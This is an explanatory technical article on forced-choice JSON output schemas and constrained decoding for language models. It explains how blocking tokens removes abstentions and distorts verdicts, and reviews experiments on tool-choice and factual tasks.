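# Forced-choice output schemas: what a language model's answer means when it could not decline

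## What a forced-choice output schema is and what it removes

A forced-choice output schema is a reply format that requires a language model to give a substantive answer from a fixed set, with no option to decline. Developers use these schemas because another program will process the reply, often without a person reading it. A program that routes support tickets, for example, needs one of six department names in a known place and can't use a paragraph about how hard the ticket was to classify. A June 2025 Red Hat article on vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, gives a simple example. The developer wants "red", "blue" or "green" but gets a sentence to the effect that the model doesn't see colour but finds green a lovely option. Restricting the output to the three permitted values reduces that sentence to "green", which removes the remark about not seeing colour that would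 have helped a reader judge how much weight to give the answer.

### Tokens, schemas and a fact-checking program

A language model writes one token, a short string of characters, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random, weighted by probability, then adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In this process, "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens like any other, and its probability depends on the model and the question.

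JSON is a common notation for data that pairs names with values inside braces. JSON Schema is a language for describing which JSON documents a program will accept. IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft specification, defines a schema as a list of rules that determine whether a JSON document belongs to a set.

Suppose, then, that a fact-checking program sends a model one claim at a time and accepts only two replies, `{"verdict": "true"}` and `{"verdict": "false"}`. Its schema looks like this:

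```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": { "verdict": { "enum": ["true", "false"] } },
  "required": ["verdict"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

An enum is a field whose value must come from a listed set. JSON Schema's *Enumerated values* gives the example of a street light that may be red, amber or green, so "blue" fails. A required field must appear in the output. The last line bars any field that the schema doesn't name. The last two lines are needed because, according to JSON Schema's *object* reference, fields are optional by default, extra fields are allowed, and even an empty object passes. Without the "required" line, the model could return `{}` and so give no answer. Without the last line, it could add a note, as in `{"verdict": "true", "note": "a guess"}`.

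OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature, which guarantees replies that fit a schema, accepts only schemas that make every field required and forbid extra fields. A model can therefore decline only through a field's value, usually null, which is JSON's marker for an empty value. According to JSON Schema's *null* reference, null is not equivalent to something being absent, so a required field that permits null must appear but may be empty. OpenAI recommends this as a way to imitate an optional field. Its example is a temperature unit whose type is "string or null" but whose enum lists only "F" and "C". Under JSON Schema's definition of an enum, null fails validation here because the list omits it. A developer who wants the model to be able to decline with null should add null to the enum and test it.

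*ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, distinguishes between a filled field, a null and a missing field because they lead to different errors. Leaving out a field whose value is in the document is an omission. Supplying a value when the correct entry is null is a hallucination, and it passes false information to the next system. A forced-choice schema prevents omissions, but when the correct entry is null, every output the schema allows is a hallucination.

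### Five replies that the schema removes

A human fact-checker writing freely could respond to a claim in many ways besides "true" and "false". The table lists five of them, each with a claim it would suit, and shows what happens if the developer adds a third value, "unknown".

| Reply | Claim that calls for it | After adding "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | An odd number of people stood in Trafalgar Square at noon on 3 May 1931. | Restored |
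| "I won't say" | My neighbour is in treatment for depression. | Available only in disguise, as ignorance |
| "Neither, the question is mistaken" | Leopards with wings fly faster than birds. | Misfiled, as if a verdict existed and nobody had found it |
| "Probably" | It will rain in Bergen on at least ten days next November. | Still lost: the model must round up to "true" or down to "unknown" |
| Silence | The program has a bug and sends an empty claim. | Still lost: some value must appear |

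The leopard example comes from a grading prompt in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026). Under that prompt, a model passes if it refuses to answer or points out the mistaken assumption. The empty claim is more plausible than it looks, because OpenAI warns developers that a model will always try to follow the schema, which can produce hallucinations when the input is unrelated to it.

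Abstention here means giving no substantive answer, whether from ignorance, unwillingness or rejection of the question. "Probably true" is not an abstention, because it answers the question and reports a degree of confidence. Researchers often use the term more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, counts expressions of uncertainty as abstention, and *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes replies with caveats. The narrower definition is more useful for schemas, because an abstention option (a value in the schema, such as "unknown" or null, that lets the model abstain) doesn't help when the model's honest answer is a hedge.

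In their survey, Wen and colleagues describe abstention with a function r(x, y) of the query x and the candidate answer y. It equals 1 when the system abstains fully, 0 when it simply answers, and something in between for mixed replies such as "I can't answer, but I suppose it might be...". The fact-checker's two-value field can express only r = 0. Adding "unknown" lets it also express r = 1, but not the values in between.

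Nor does a lone "unknown" record why the model abstained. Wen and colleagues derive r from three separate judgements: whether the query has an answer at all, how confident the model is, and whether answering is compatible with human values such as privacy and safety. Any one of these can push r to 1 by itself. Kirichenko and colleagues sort the occasions for abstaining more finely, into six:

- nobody knows the answer
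- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal viewpoint
- the context lacks a needed detail
- the user's intention is unclear

Different reasons for answering "unknown" call for different next steps. If the answer may be outdated, the next step is a search. In one example, a question about how much Prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, the next step is to ask what the dog weighs. A program that receives only "unknown" can't tell which to do.

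A developer can restore more of what the schema removes by adding values for "declined" and "ill-posed", a numerical confidence field, or a free-text field. Free text matters a good deal. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave models support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed and asked them to fill in a form about the customer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented a value for the required sentiment enum in 20 of 20 trials, for instance inferring "frustrated" from the ticket's priority and contact history. In the same forms, it invented a customer quotation in 0 of 20 trials, because that field accepted any string and the model wrote that no quote was available. The model filled in both fields at the same time and from the same evidence, but only the quotation field had room for a disclaimer.

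### Three strengths of forcing

So far "the program accepts only two replies" has been left vague, and it can mean at least three things.

The weakest is an instruction in the prompt that describes the format and asks the model to keep to it. Models sometimes disobey. In another part of the same study, Usman showed models a social-media post with counts of likes and replies but not the replies themselves, and asked for the crowd's sentiment in a required field. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, broke the format in 40 of 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields honestly. Most format failures are more mundane. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 formatting tasks without enforcement, and they matched the schema in 78.6% to 100% of them. Typical failures were prices written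 as text instead of numbers, or a missing field. A reply that breaks the format is therefore weak evidence that the model was trying to decline, unless someone reads the reply.

The next level of enforcement is to check each reply and discard or retry any that don't fit the schema. OpenAI advises this for its older JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but no particular schema. The model can decline, but the log omits the refusal. This selection effect can be large. Suppose a model declines to judge a given claim nine times in ten, and a program asks up to twenty times, stopping at the first verdict. If the attempts are independent, the log will contain a verdict with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and won't show that the model usually declined. Discarding replies without retrying distorts the record less, provided the program records the gaps.

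Many retry loops also change the question, because they send the validation error back to the model along with its failed reply. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, measured the effect in a related case, a schema that sets a minimum number of list entries. They asked models to list items such as the requests in an email, with a stated minimum of three or five, when the document held fewer. Some models returned a short list, which was often truthful. The researchers sent each short list back once with only the validation error. For the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B, the share of these lists with more entries than the document supported rose from 10.0% to 69.0%, and for Kimi K3 it rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. As Barali and Paudel point out, compliance is unsurprising because the error message repeats the minimum, but the retry can still replace a truthful reply with a padded one.

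Constrained decoding is the strongest form. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the required format, then picks one from the rest. A post on the JSON Schema blog (2025) illustrates this with a field for a user's name. Once the model has written the field's name and the colon, only tokens that begin a string remain. In the fact-checker, once the output has reached `{"verdict": "`, only tokens that lead to "true" or "false" remain. The model therefore cannot refuse in prose, however probable a refusal was.

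Both constrained-decoding tools that Chavan tried brought all five models to 100% valid output, but the content of valid output can still be meaningless. One model, forced to produce a correctly formed command for sending an email, wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the message body.

Barali and Paudel also compared asking for a minimum number of entries with enforcing it, using the same prompt for both. On 105 documents that contained nothing of the kind requested, eight open-weight models listed at least one substantive item in 34.9% of outputs when the schema stated no minimum. A minimum of one entry raised this to 42.3% when it was only shown in the prompt, and to 82.4% when the decoder also enforced it. The entries were strings, so a model under enforcement could still write "none found" as its one entry, whereas a two-value enum would limit it to the two listed values.

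Studies of accuracy are more mixed on whether the harm comes from requesting a format or enforcing it in the decoder. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that merely requesting a format lowered the accuracy of six open-weight models by 3.9 percentage points on average, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for three models. The effect of the request ranged from a gain of 5.7 points to a loss of 3.4, while enforcement lowered one model's accuracy by 1.2 points and another's by 25.3. Three models is a small sample, and which step does more harm probably depends on the model. These figures also concern problems that have an answer, where the format governs only how the model writes it down. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Janghoon Lee, 2026) distinguishes JSON schemas in general, which restrict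 how an answer may be written, from enums, which restrict which answers are possible. In the paper's example, a program picks a tool for a task, or "None" if no tool fits. If the developer leaves "None" off the list and enforces the list, the model cannot abstain, so a test of whether it abstains would measure nothing.

### Other meanings of "forced choice"

Survey and test designers use "forced choice" for two other things. In survey design, a forced-choice question asks for a yes or a no on every item in a list ("Do you own a bicycle? A car? A boat?") instead of asking respondents to tick all that apply. This is meant to make them consider each item, and the format can include a "don't know" column. In personality testing, a forced-choice item asks which of two equally flattering statements describes the person better, such as "I finish what I start" and "I am easy to get along with". Both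 may be true of the same person. The format is meant to stop candidates from agreeing with everything that sounds good, and it produces a ranking of traits within one person.

When applied to a schema, "forced-choice" means that the respondent cannot withhold an answer. Neither of the other two meanings depends on this. The term's use in perception research is closer, because an observer must say in which of two intervals a faint light appeared, even after seeing nothing.

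### What a logged "true" leaves open

The fact-checking program's log might hold `{"verdict": "true"}` next to the claim about Trafalgar Square. If the developer only asked for the format, the model could have written something else, so the verdict is at least some evidence about the model. If the program retried until it got a verdict, this one may have followed a dozen refusals. If the decoder enforced the schema, the same line would appear whether the model strongly favoured "true", slightly favoured it, or put nearly all its probability on a reply that the software blocked. The line looks the same in each case, and a person who reads it on a website will probably take it for a statement that somebody, or something, stands behind. Philosophers call such a statement an assertion, meaning that it presents something as true and that others can hold the speaker to account for it. What may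 a reader infer from that "true", and did the model assert it?

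## How constrained decoding yields an answer when the model would have declined

Constrained decoding always produces an answer because it chooses only among the permitted tokens, however little probability the model gave them. A model that would almost certainly have written "I don't know" therefore returns a verdict, just like a model that would have given one anyway.

### Blocking and rescaling

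In ordinary generation, the model computes a probability p(z) for every token z and the software picks one. Constrained decoding adds two steps before each pick:

1. The software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, and sets the probability of every other token to zero.
2. It divides each remaining probability by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.

In practice, excluding forbidden tokens and rescaling the probabilities of the rest is a single operation. In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) explain that the model first gives every token a raw score, and the software then replaces the score of each forbidden token with minus infinity. The usual conversion of scores into probabilities gives those tokens zero and divides all the probability among the others. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023),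 an early description of the method, calls it pruning and notes that it works with any rule for choosing tokens.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give a name to the total in step 2. They call it the feasible mass, α, and it is the probability that the model gave to all permitted next tokens before the software blocked the others. For a permitted token, the new probability is

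q(z) = p(z) / α

and for any other token it is zero. They measure how far q has moved from p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It averages log(q(z)/p(z)) over the tokens that q can produce. That ratio is 1/α for every permitted token, so the average is simply

KL = log(1/α)

With natural logarithms, the KL is measured in nats. If the model put all its probability on permitted tokens, α is 1 and the KL is zero. As α approaches zero, the KL grows without limit.

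### Two claims with the same output

Suppose for now that the fact-checker doesn't use JSON, so a valid reply is the bare word "true" or "false". Suppose also that each word is one token and the model stops after writing it. The program sends two of the earlier claims, one about rain in Bergen and the other about an odd number of people in Trafalgar Square. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Rain in Bergen | Trafalgar Square |
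|---|---|---|
| p("true") | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| p("false") | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Blocked probability | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Feasible mass α | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| KL = log(1/α) | 0.05 nats | 3.0 nats |
| q("true") | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| q("false") | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Dividing both numbers by α keeps their ratio at three to two, so the two claims end up with the same probabilities. If the software picks the most probable token, it logs "true" for both claims. If it draws at random, it logs "true" six times in ten for each claim. A developer who stores the rescaled probability as a confidence score gets 0.60 for both. The claims differ only in α, which neither the log nor the confidence score includes.

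Reddy and colleagues also point out that, by this measure, no distribution confined to the permitted tokens is closer to p than q is. The decoder makes the smallest change that guarantees a valid next token, but for the Trafalgar Square claim that change makes "true" twenty times as probable as it was.

Some researchers regard this as harmless or even helpful. Since α is never more than 1, dividing by it cannot lower the probability of a permitted answer. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, use this to prove that the method does not reduce accuracy if the prompt, the expected format and the model's preceding reasoning stay the same and the constraint permits the correct answer. In their tests on open-weight models, constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding with the same prompt and format.

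The last condition fails for the Trafalgar Square claim. Nobody knows how many people were there, so the correct reply is to abstain, which the decoder prevents. The proof can even make this harm look like an improvement. If an answer key listed the claim as true, and the scorer accepted only the bare word, blocking would raise expected accuracy from 3% to 60%.

Reddy and colleagues, by contrast, measured large drops in accuracy on problems that do have answers. They gave six models 500 mathematics problems with a prompt describing a JSON format, then enforced the format without changing the prompt. Accuracy fell by a further 9.4 to 27.6 percentage points. This result is probably compatible with the proof, which holds the reasoning fixed. The models had to write their working as well as their answer inside the JSON, so enforcement could change their reasoning.

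### What the blocked probability may contain

The software blocks tokens based on their form, regardless of the answer they would have led to. It blocks "I" at the start of "I don't know", but also "The" at the start of "The claim is true". If the list contains only lower-case words, it blocks "True" as well. An α of 0.05 therefore does not mean there was a 95% chance that the model would have declined.

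Suppose the developer switches the constraint off and collects 100 free replies to the Trafalgar Square claim, again with invented numbers:

| Free reply | Number | Would the decoder allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bare word "true" | 3 | Yes |
| The bare word "false" | 2 | Yes |
| A sentence that calls the claim true | 29 | No |
| A sentence that calls the claim false | 6 | No |
| An abstention | 60 | No |

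The model abstained 60 times, not 95. Of the 40 replies that gave a verdict, 32 (80%) called the claim true. The decoder's figure is 60% because it reflects only the five replies that happened to be a single word. The constrained output therefore hides the abstentions and misstates the split among the verdicts. α could be just as low even if the model never abstained.

Lee found something close to this in *Repair, Not Improvement*, which tested small models on the tool-choice task described earlier, with "None" on the permitted list. When Lee sent the prompts as plain text to be continued, the median share of first-token probability outside the list was 0.27 for the 4-billion-parameter model in English. It rose to 0.99 when Lee sent the same prompts in a chat format. The models now began their replies by repeating the cue, as in "tool: None", and no permitted answer begins with "tool". In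 that format, the two larger models were better at abstaining when they wrote freely. A constrained decoder would have blocked nearly all the first-token probability, even though the replies often went on to give a permitted answer.

Enforcing the list can also have quite different effects at the same feasible mass, α. Lee's exploratory comparison covered correct abstentions where the decoder would block between 0.46 and 0.52 of the probability. For the smallest model, enforcing the list overturned all 40 abstentions in English but only 5 of the 35 in Korean. These are repeated runs of a handful of questions, so the exact rates mean little, but α clearly did not determine the outcome.

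A low α is therefore a reason to check what the decoder removed. To do that, the developer has to let the model write freely and sort the replies by meaning. Measuring α requires the probabilities before blocking, but a server may return them for only the most probable tokens. Lee worked from such a partial list, which gives a lower bound on the blocked share.

### When the answer sits inside JSON

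The fact-checker's real schema requires output that begins with `{"verdict": "` rather than a bare word. If the software also fixes the spacing, all the text before the verdict is predetermined. The software writes this opening however low a probability the model assigns it.

Suppose the model gave the opening brace a probability of 0.02 after the Trafalgar Square claim, because it would most likely have started a sentence. The brace is the only permitted token, so its rescaled probability is 1. The model then computes the next probabilities from text that includes the brace, just as it would if it had generated the brace unconstrained. Once the text reads `{"verdict": "`, a verdict is the natural continuation. The model might now put 0.57 on "true" and 0.38 on "false", the same figures as for the rain claim. Anyone who measures α only at the answer slot will get 0.57 + 0.38 = 0.95 and conclude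 that the constraint hardly mattered.

A developer should therefore read α both at the start of the output and at the answer slot. At the start, α shows how probable the required opening was, and a low value may come from an abstention, a verdict in prose or just a habit of putting a line of formatting before any JSON. At the answer slot, it shows how much probability the model gave the allowed tokens once it was inside the format. A low value there suggests abstention more strongly, because the blocked tokens may begin "unknown" or "unverifiable", though they may also begin "mostly true" or "yes".

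Reddy and colleagues show that the KL for the whole output equals the sum of log(1/α) over its tokens, averaged over the outputs that the constrained decoder produces. In this example, the brace contributes about 3.9 nats and the verdict 0.05. Averaging α over every token would obscure the brace's contribution, because the output has only one improbable brace among many predictable quotation marks and colons.

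Forced opening tokens can also change the answer. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only a JSON object with the answer. The feasible mass was close to zero for the early tokens and stayed below 0.53 throughout. The model answered 27 with a probability of 0.46, although x is 14. Since 27 is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step, the model may have needed the working that the format left out. This is a single example, but it shows that probabilities at the slot depend on the forced text as well as the question, and can differ from those the model would have given after writing its own reply.

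### Why a high feasible mass does not prove willingness

Even if α is high at both points, the model might have declined under a different prompt. The feasible mass reflects only what the decoder removed, and the prompt changes p before the decoder starts. "Reply with true or false and nothing else" lowers the probability of "I don't know" in p. If the model follows this instruction, α can be 0.99, leaving the decoder almost nothing to block. Barali and Paudel's experiment is an example of such pressure from the prompt, since merely showing models a minimum number of list entries made them invent more.

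Suppose the model abstains from judging a claim in 70 of 100 replies when the prompt invites it to, and in 2 of 100 when the prompt demands a verdict. With the demanding prompt, α might be 0.98 and the KL about 0.02 nats. Those figures would be accurate, but they wouldn't reflect the 68 abstentions that the wording removed. A developer can detect this only by changing the prompt and comparing unconstrained replies. No prompt is perfectly neutral, since an invitation to abstain also influences the model, but the size of the difference shows how much the verdict depends on the wording.

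Training can have the same effect as a demanding prompt. A model that learned from many examples to fill in every field of a JSON object will give high probability to a verdict as soon as it sees the format. It may still be able to say that nobody could know when it answers the same question in free text.

### Blocking tokens compared with conditioning on whole replies

Constrained decoding distorts longer outputs further, when words after the verdict also matter, because the software checks at each step whether a token could lead to a valid output and ignores how likely it is to do so. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) formalised this problem and illustrated it by asking the model Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. The model complied about 90% of the time when writing freely, but 30% of the time under a grammar that accepts any five-digit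 string starting with 1 and only one string starting with 0, which is 00000.

The problem began at the first digit, where the model gave 0 and 1 about equal probability. Both were permitted, so the decoder chose 0 about half the time. After that it could only write 00000, which ends in the wrong digit and which the model would almost never have produced freely. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the example to counting. If a model picks every digit at random, the 17 valid strings are equally probable, so 00000 should turn up one time in 17, but token-by-token blocking produces it half the time.

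The alternative is to condition on whole replies, which means keeping the model's probabilities for complete valid outputs and rescaling only those. To do this one token at a time, the software would multiply p(z) by the chance that the model, writing freely after z, produces a valid output. Park and colleagues call this chance the expected future grammaticality. Ordinary blocking treats it as 1 whenever it is above zero. Alpay and Senturk proved that the two methods give the same next-token probabilities only when this chance is equal for all permitted tokens.

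When a fact-checking model would qualify one verdict more often than the other, blocking invalid tokens one at a time can favor a different verdict than conditioning on whole valid replies. Suppose the model gives "true" a probability of 0.57 at the answer slot and "false" 0.38. After "true" it would close the object only 10% of the time, and otherwise add a field that the schema forbids, such as `"note": "no reliable source"`. After "false" it would close the object 90% of the time. Complete valid replies then have relative weights of 0.057 for "true" and 0.342 for "false", so conditioning on whole replies gives "true" a probability of 14%. Token-by-token blocking gives "true" 60%, because it ignores how often the model would have gone on to add the note, and then stops the model from adding it.

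Repeating the same prompt until an unconstrained reply fits the schema samples exactly from the whole-reply distribution. Replacing this retry loop with constrained decoding may therefore change which verdicts appear, even with the same model and schema. Retrying becomes very slow when valid replies are rare, and *GrammarRL* (2026) describes computing the exact probabilities as generally impractical because it requires the total probability of every valid continuation. Park and colleagues approximate these probabilities by learning from repeated samples, but according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), their method can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. Özgü and colleagues instead trained a small program to estimate the missing factor. In their tests, it reduced the KL divergence between the output and the whole-reply distribution by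 a factor of about four to five, and took at most 1.25 times as long as ordinary blocking.

None of these corrections recovers an abstention, because they restore the right proportions only among valid replies, and under a forced-choice schema every valid reply is a verdict. In the bare-word version of the Trafalgar Square example, conditioning on whole replies gives the same 60% as blocking, because both count only the five one-word replies. It doesn't recover the 60 abstentions or the 80% among all the verdicts.

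### Drafting freely before filling in the schema

Reddy and colleagues propose a different remedy, draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes a free reply. The software then adds this draft to the prompt and generates the structured output under the usual constraint. The permitted tokens stay the same, but their probabilities change because the prompt now includes the model's working. With a draft, the model in the equation example gave 14 a probability close to 1.

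Across six models and four sets of mathematics and logic problems, drafting raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%. On the 500 mathematics problems, the feasible mass rose for every model, including from 0.46 to 0.82 for the smallest. The second step mostly copies the first. Reddy and colleagues report for four models that a correct draft led to a correct final answer in 72.9% to 83.6% of cases, while a wrong draft did so in 0.2% to 3.3%. Feasible mass measures how much the constraint distorts the second step, and they caution that it does not directly measure whether the reasoning is correct.

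When a question calls for abstention, the model can decline in the draft. For example, it might write that no record could settle how many people stood in Trafalgar Square. If the schema still offers only "true" and "false", the second step will produce a verdict anyway, right after a text explaining why there should be none. Keeping the draft lets a program check it for an abstention and withhold the verdict, or store both so that a later reader sees the disagreement. The feasible mass at the slot may also become easier to interpret, since a model that has just written that it can't tell will probably put much of its probability there on words like "unknown". Reddy and colleagues did not test this, and later experiments on factual and tool-choice tasks measure more directly how many abstentions a constraint removes.

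One option in their method could work against abstention. When the model writes several drafts, the software can sum the logarithm of the feasible mass over each output's tokens and keep the output with the highest total. This makes sense for a mathematics problem, because it favours drafts that fit the format easily. Under a forced-choice schema, though, a draft that reaches a verdict will usually fit more easily than one that declines. Even if nine out of ten drafts abstained, the software could well select the one that didn't.

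### Token probabilities, belief and intention

All of these quantities describe text, so a value of p("true") = 0.57 means that the model would write the token "true" next 57% of the time given this prompt. It does not mean that the model assigns the claim a 57% probability of being true. The model may assign some of the probability for the same verdict to "True", "Yes" or "The", and some of the probability on "true" may be there because the word is common in that position.

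A model can also be confident in its tokens because the type of question is familiar. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) examined a model's attempt at a geometry and probability problem that lacked facts needed to solve it. The model filled in the missing facts itself and showed little uncertainty from token to token, which the paper says is probably because it had seen many similar problems that were complete. After training that rewarded checking for missing conditions, the model showed more uncertainty on such problems and abstained. A fact-checker that gives 0.99 to "true" may likewise be responding to the claim's phrasing.

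The model's intention is even harder to infer from these numbers. Free replies such as "I don't know" show that the model tends to decline in a given context, but not whether it has anything like a belief about its own ignorance or an aim of not misleading the reader. Software outside the model blocks tokens after the model has computed its scores. Once the software has added "true" to the text, the model processes that token like any other and will often justify it if asked. A fluent defence of the Trafalgar Square verdict would therefore be poor evidence that the model had meant to give it.

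## Experiments on factual and tool-choice tasks with and without a way to decline

To count the abstentions that a schema removes, a researcher needs questions for which abstaining is the correct answer. Tool-choice tasks provide such questions. A language model acting as a router picks a tool to handle a user's request, or "None" if no tool fits, so a researcher can make "None" the correct answer by leaving the right tool off the list.

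### Enforcing a list that includes "None"

MetaTool, a benchmark for tool choice, contains 995 requests that each appear twice, once with the right tool among ten candidates and once with ten candidates that don't include it. Janghoon Lee drew 200 of these pairs at random for *Repair, Not Improvement*, which gave 200 cases that need a tool and 200 that call for abstention. Lee tested three small open-weight Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on every case in English and again with the user's request translated into Korean.

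The prompt was always the same and told the model to answer "None" if no tool applied. Lee varied only how the software handled the reply:

- **Free:** the model could write up to 256 tokens, including an explanation.
- **Stopped:** the software ended the reply at the first line break.
- **Enum:** the model had one line, and the decoder allowed only the ten tool names and "None".

The enforced list of options included "None" throughout, so the experiment measures how often a model stops abstaining even though it still has the option to abstain. The nearest equivalent for the fact-checking program is a schema with "unknown" as a third value.

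The stopped condition is needed because an enum both limits which words the model may write and ends the reply as soon as one permitted answer is complete. Comparing only free and enum replies would mix the two effects.

| Model, language | Correct abstentions: free | Stopped | Enum | Change, free to enum | Change in correct tool choices, free to enum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% | −29.5 | +17.0 |
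| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% | +1.5 | +62.7 |

Compared with free replies, the enum lowered abstention accuracy by a statistically clear margin in four of the six combinations and raised it by such a margin in none. It raised tool-choice accuracy in all six. The two smaller models became more likely to name a tool whether or not one fitted. In cases that called for abstention, the share of their replies naming a tool rose by 17 to 24 percentage points. The 4B model's tool-choice accuracy rose so much because its free replies often named several tools, which Lee scored as wrong. In English, just stopping the reply at the first line raised its tool-choice accuracy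 by 53.7 points, and the enum added only 5.9.

Averaged over both kinds of case, the enum raises accuracy by 7.7 points, but that average assumes that half of all requests lack a suitable tool and that both kinds of error are equally harmful. With the 1.7B model's English figures, the enum raises overall accuracy only if fewer than about 30% of requests lack a suitable tool. A developer whose router mostly receives requests it can serve may well accept that. If a wrong call sends money or deletes a file, the two kinds of error are not equally harmful, and the 30% threshold no longer applies.

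### Restored and overturned abstentions

For the smallest model in Korean, abstention accuracy differs by only half a point between the free and enum conditions because two large effects nearly cancelled out. Cutting the reply off at the first line (the stopped condition) lowered accuracy by 20.0 points, and adding the enum then raised it by 19.5.

Across all six combinations, Lee found 698 replies that were wrong when merely stopped but became correct abstentions under the enum. Of these, 545 had contained no readable answer, neither a tool name nor "None". The rest were readable but wrong, and none was a correct abstention that the scoring rule had rejected for mentioning a tool too early. Lee concludes that the enum makes output readable without changing the model's judgement.

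This result also means that a logged "None" can be poor evidence that the model was trying to decline. In those 545 cases "None" was the correct selection, but the decoder produced it from text with no answer in it, just as it might produce a tool name from such text.

Changes in the other direction were more common. Lee's accuracy figures imply that the enum overturned roughly 1,180 abstentions that were correct under the stop rule alone. All these counts come from five runs of the same 200 requests in two languages, so the number of independent cases is far smaller.

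Lee also asked whether the blocked probability at the first token (one minus the feasible mass) predicts how much abstention accuracy is lost under the enum. In an analysis added after the main results were in, the loss appeared unrelated to blocked probability up to about 0.48 and rose steeply above that point. The 95% interval for the threshold runs from 0.32 to 0.52.

The 0.48 figure is not a safety limit, because the enum also overturned correct abstentions when it blocked less of the probability. In English, it overturned 38% of the 4B model's correct abstentions where it blocked 0.20 to 0.26, and all 30 of the 1.7B model's where it blocked 0.33 to 0.40. For the smallest model, the blocked share did not reliably predict which abstentions the enum would overturn.

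The experiment has other limits. The models are tiny by current standards, and Lee ran them on one software stack and sent the prompts as plain text to be continued, not in the chat format most products use. The abstention prompts contained two worked examples with the answer "None", which probably inflated the abstention rates in every column. These examples can't explain the differences between columns, because the prompts were identical. Contrary to Lee's prediction, Korean did not lose more abstentions than English.

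### Why other studies find gains from enforcement

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, ran four other small models on the same benchmark, again with "None" in the enum. Their results point in both directions:

| Model | Correct abstentions without the enum | With the enum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.6% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 53.5% | 66.2% |
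| Llama3.2-3B | 43.6% | 72.3% |

The model that abstained best without the enum lost the most, and the two that abstained worst gained. Janghoon Lee found the same pattern in an exploratory comparison of sixteen models. For each extra point of abstention accuracy under the stop rule, the effect of adding the enum was about 0.58 points lower. Part of this pattern arises because a high score has more room to fall. Still, it suggests that an enum moves models towards a middling rate of abstention, and that a developer can't tell which way a model will move without testing it.

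How often a model selects "None" also depends partly on how the other options are worded. Lee, Song and their co-authors replaced the tool names with ones that each model tends to generate for the same descriptions, without changing what the tools did. With the enum in force, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's abstention accuracy from 60.9% to 74.5% and lowered Llama3.2-3B's from 72.3% to 65.5%.

*The Format Tax* found only a small average loss from enforcement, but Lee and colleagues expressly exclude function calling, the general term for tool use, from their conclusions. Their accuracy tests would also miss some of the losses described here. The tests were mathematics problems, science questions and logic puzzles, all of which have an answer, so a model that stopped abstaining would not score lower on them.

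Nguyen and colleagues, however, argue that constrained decoding usually helps. Across eleven open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters, they found the most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, with what they call validity constraints, which rule out answers of the wrong type or length. Janghoon Lee's enum met their condition that the correct answer be permitted, but abstentions still disappeared.

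The scoring probably explains this. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if software can't extract it in the expected format, so an unconstrained model gets no credit for abstaining in its own words. Janghoon Lee's scorer searched the free replies for "None" and gave credit even when an explanation surrounded it. An enum can therefore remove correct abstentions that Nguyen and colleagues would never have counted. Their comparison is relevant to a developer whose program can read only a bare word, but it leaves out the replies that matter to a reader who wants to know what the model would have said.

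Enforcing a schema can make a model less accurate even when the schema permits the correct answer. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. The model got 91.5% of the entries right when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% right when the schema was enforced, although all the output was valid in both conditions. In 102 of the 104 failures under enforcement, the only error was the length of the meeting. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar would have accepted. Nothing in the output marked the wrong values as doubtful. This result comes from one small model on one task.

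Larger and newer models do better on accuracy. Lee and colleagues found little or no loss from requesting a format in Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano. But enforcing XML, another data format, on GPT-5.4-nano lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 59.4 points, and the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Janghoon Lee's experiment didn't include any of these three models, so their good results on solvable problems don't show that they would still abstain under an enum.

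### Schemas that leave no way out

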